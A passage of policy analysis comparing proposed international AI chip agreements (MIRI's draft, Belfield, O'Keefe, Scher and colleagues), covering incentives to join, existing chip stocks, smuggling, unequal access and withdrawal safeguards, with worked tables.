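Under the formula from the ozone models, a state gains by joining when V(2s − 1) > c, where V is the value of its chip trade, s is the parties' share of that trade, and c is the cost of accepting the agreement's limits. The formula assumes that members must stop trading with non-parties. The AI proposals restrict what members sell but not what they buy, so a host that imports all its chips could join and still buy from a producer outside the agreement. For such a host, the condition becomes Vs > c.

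| Parties' share of supply | Highest cost at which joining pays, if members give up non-party trade | Highest cost if they can still buy from non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (the ozone treaty's minimum share of consumption) | 33% of V | 67% of V |
| 80% (roughly the share in 2030 if China stays out and expands very quickly) | 60% of V | 80% of V |
| 95% (2026, without China) | 90% of V | 95% of V |
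| 100% (with China) | 100% of V | 100% of V |

A chip coalition would therefore start from a much stronger position than the ozone parties did. A government that wants chips to run AI models in its hospitals and ministries should join, because it would lose nearly all its supply by staying out and the cap would have little effect on it.

A government that wants to build its own frontier model, however, values the chips mainly for training that the treaty would forbid, so c could be close to V. If it also expects military power or prestige from the model, c could be higher than V, and then it will not join for the sake of chips, even if the parties control the entire supply. Yet this is the kind of government the cap most needs to cover. To get it to join, the parties would have to offer it something else or threaten it with more than the loss of chips.

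Rental further weakens the incentive to join. In the earlier example, V is 25 and c is 10. At 95 per cent of supply, a state that stays out loses 23.75, which is more than c, so it joins. If it can rent chips in party states and keep 60 per cent of the value it would otherwise lose, it loses only 9.5, which is less than c, so it stays out. Scher and colleagues leave rental open because the rented chips would remain under monitoring. They add that parties could later ban it and could also cut non-parties off from AI models offered over the internet.

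### How long existing chips would remain a threat

A ban on sales does not remove the chips a non-party already has. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100, as in the earlier examples, different stocks would need these times to complete a training run:

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (the threshold Belfield cites for extra scrutiny) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
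| 5,000 | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |

Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, so they calculate that 16 chips would need two years.

Suppose that a non-party has 100,000 H100s when sales stop and that 10 per cent of its stock fails each year. In the last column, smugglers also bring in 5,000 chips a year.

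| Years after the ban | No smuggling | 5,000 smuggled chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 90,500 |
| 3 | 72,900 | 86,450 |

The stock keeps shrinking towards zero without smuggling, but if 5,000 smuggled chips arrive each year, it levels off at 50,000, where 5,000 chips also fail each year.

For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the difference between the columns hardly matters. After three years, the smaller stock could reach the cap in nine and a half hours and the larger one in eight. A single year's smuggled chips could reach it in six days. Even the 300 chips that dealers in China described as a typical order would need about 96 days. Without smuggling, the original stock would have to shrink by 10 per cent a year for nearly 70 years before it needed a full year to reach the cap.

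The main worry is that a non-party could far exceed the cap. In a year, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a thousand times what the treaty would allow any party to use for one model. Reaching the cap would not by itself make a non-party dangerous, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025.

Belfield answers the objection about existing stocks by pointing out that chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company without them soon falls behind. This is a good reply if the parties keep developing AI, as they would under Belfield's agreement. It is much weaker under MIRI's treaty, because the cap would hold the parties back and an outsider with old chips would be less likely to fall behind.

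Better training methods make old chips more dangerous too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, the remaining 72,900 chips could do work that would have taken almost two million at the start. This is one reason their treaty restricts research on training methods, but that rule would not bind a non-party.

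They propose to deal with existing stocks by finding the chips. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the old stock will remain a risk even though new production will soon far exceed it. Intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but sites with fewer than 100 might be very hard to detect.

A stock of chips would be harder to find if it were split among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could work together on one large training run. They therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Tracking works best for future sales. Old sales records may show who bought the chips a non-party already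 has, but the parties would still need the host country's cooperation to inspect them.

### Unequal access

Belfield expects critics to compare the Secure Chips Agreement to the NPT, which many states resent because it lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. Large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object if they lost access while still setting up their regulation. Belfield replies that American controls already restrict chip sales, and that under the agreement excluded states would at least know how to regain access.

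This is a fair answer to a state already under restrictions, but it offers little to one that can buy chips freely today. That state would be accepting new rules just to keep the access it already has. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing gives such a state a better reason to join, if the richer members pay for the benefits. O'Keefe admits that similar promises in earlier treaties disappointed many poorer countries and that arms-control bodies are often short of money.

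The MIRI draft applies its cap to every party, including the United States and China, so no group of states has a permanent right to train larger models. But it gives those two countries more control over decisions than the other parties. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each training run above 10²² FLOP, wherever it took place, and the two governments could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because the two countries lead in AI and because it would allow quick action. They accept that other powerful states would join only if it served their interests, and leave open which of them might gain a seat on the council.

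### Encouraging rival producers

A chip ban gives excluded states a reason to smuggle, to build their own chip industries and to develop training methods that need fewer chips. Belfield replies that export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is relatively small and that China is years if not decades away from self-sufficiency.

The point about smuggling looks weaker now that Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. The forecast about self-sufficiency has proved more accurate, since Huawei's output in 2026 is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. But even a small producer could supply enough chips to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP many times over.

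O'Keefe concedes that if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined. Scher and colleagues would make China a founder of their agreement, which would put the most likely rival supplier under the same monitoring as TSMC. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

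Scher and Thiergart think export controls are useful even before any treaty exists, because keeping chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a later agreement would need. This is a reason to restrict sales early, but every year of restrictions also gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would make a coalition that excludes China less effective.

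### Leaving after building up a stock

A state could join, buy chips for several years and then withdraw. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. The council could also limit the world's annual chip production so that no party stockpiled many more than it needed.

Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members respond faster to an outsider, but 12 months would better protect the remaining parties from a member that leaves. Neither period would help much if the departing government ignored it, because a government with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap on the day it announced its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

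They suggest stronger safeguards that the parties could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could place important data centres in third countries. Belfield proposes similar controls, including chips that start a large training run only after all the parties have approved it.

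These safeguards depend on hardware that can resist tampering by a government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such hardware would take two to five years to develop, and they think retrofitting existing chips could take another year or two. Until then, their treaty would rely on inspectors inside the data centres, whom a state leaving the treaty could expel.

Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give the other parties far more time, since a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of AI that make joining attractive.
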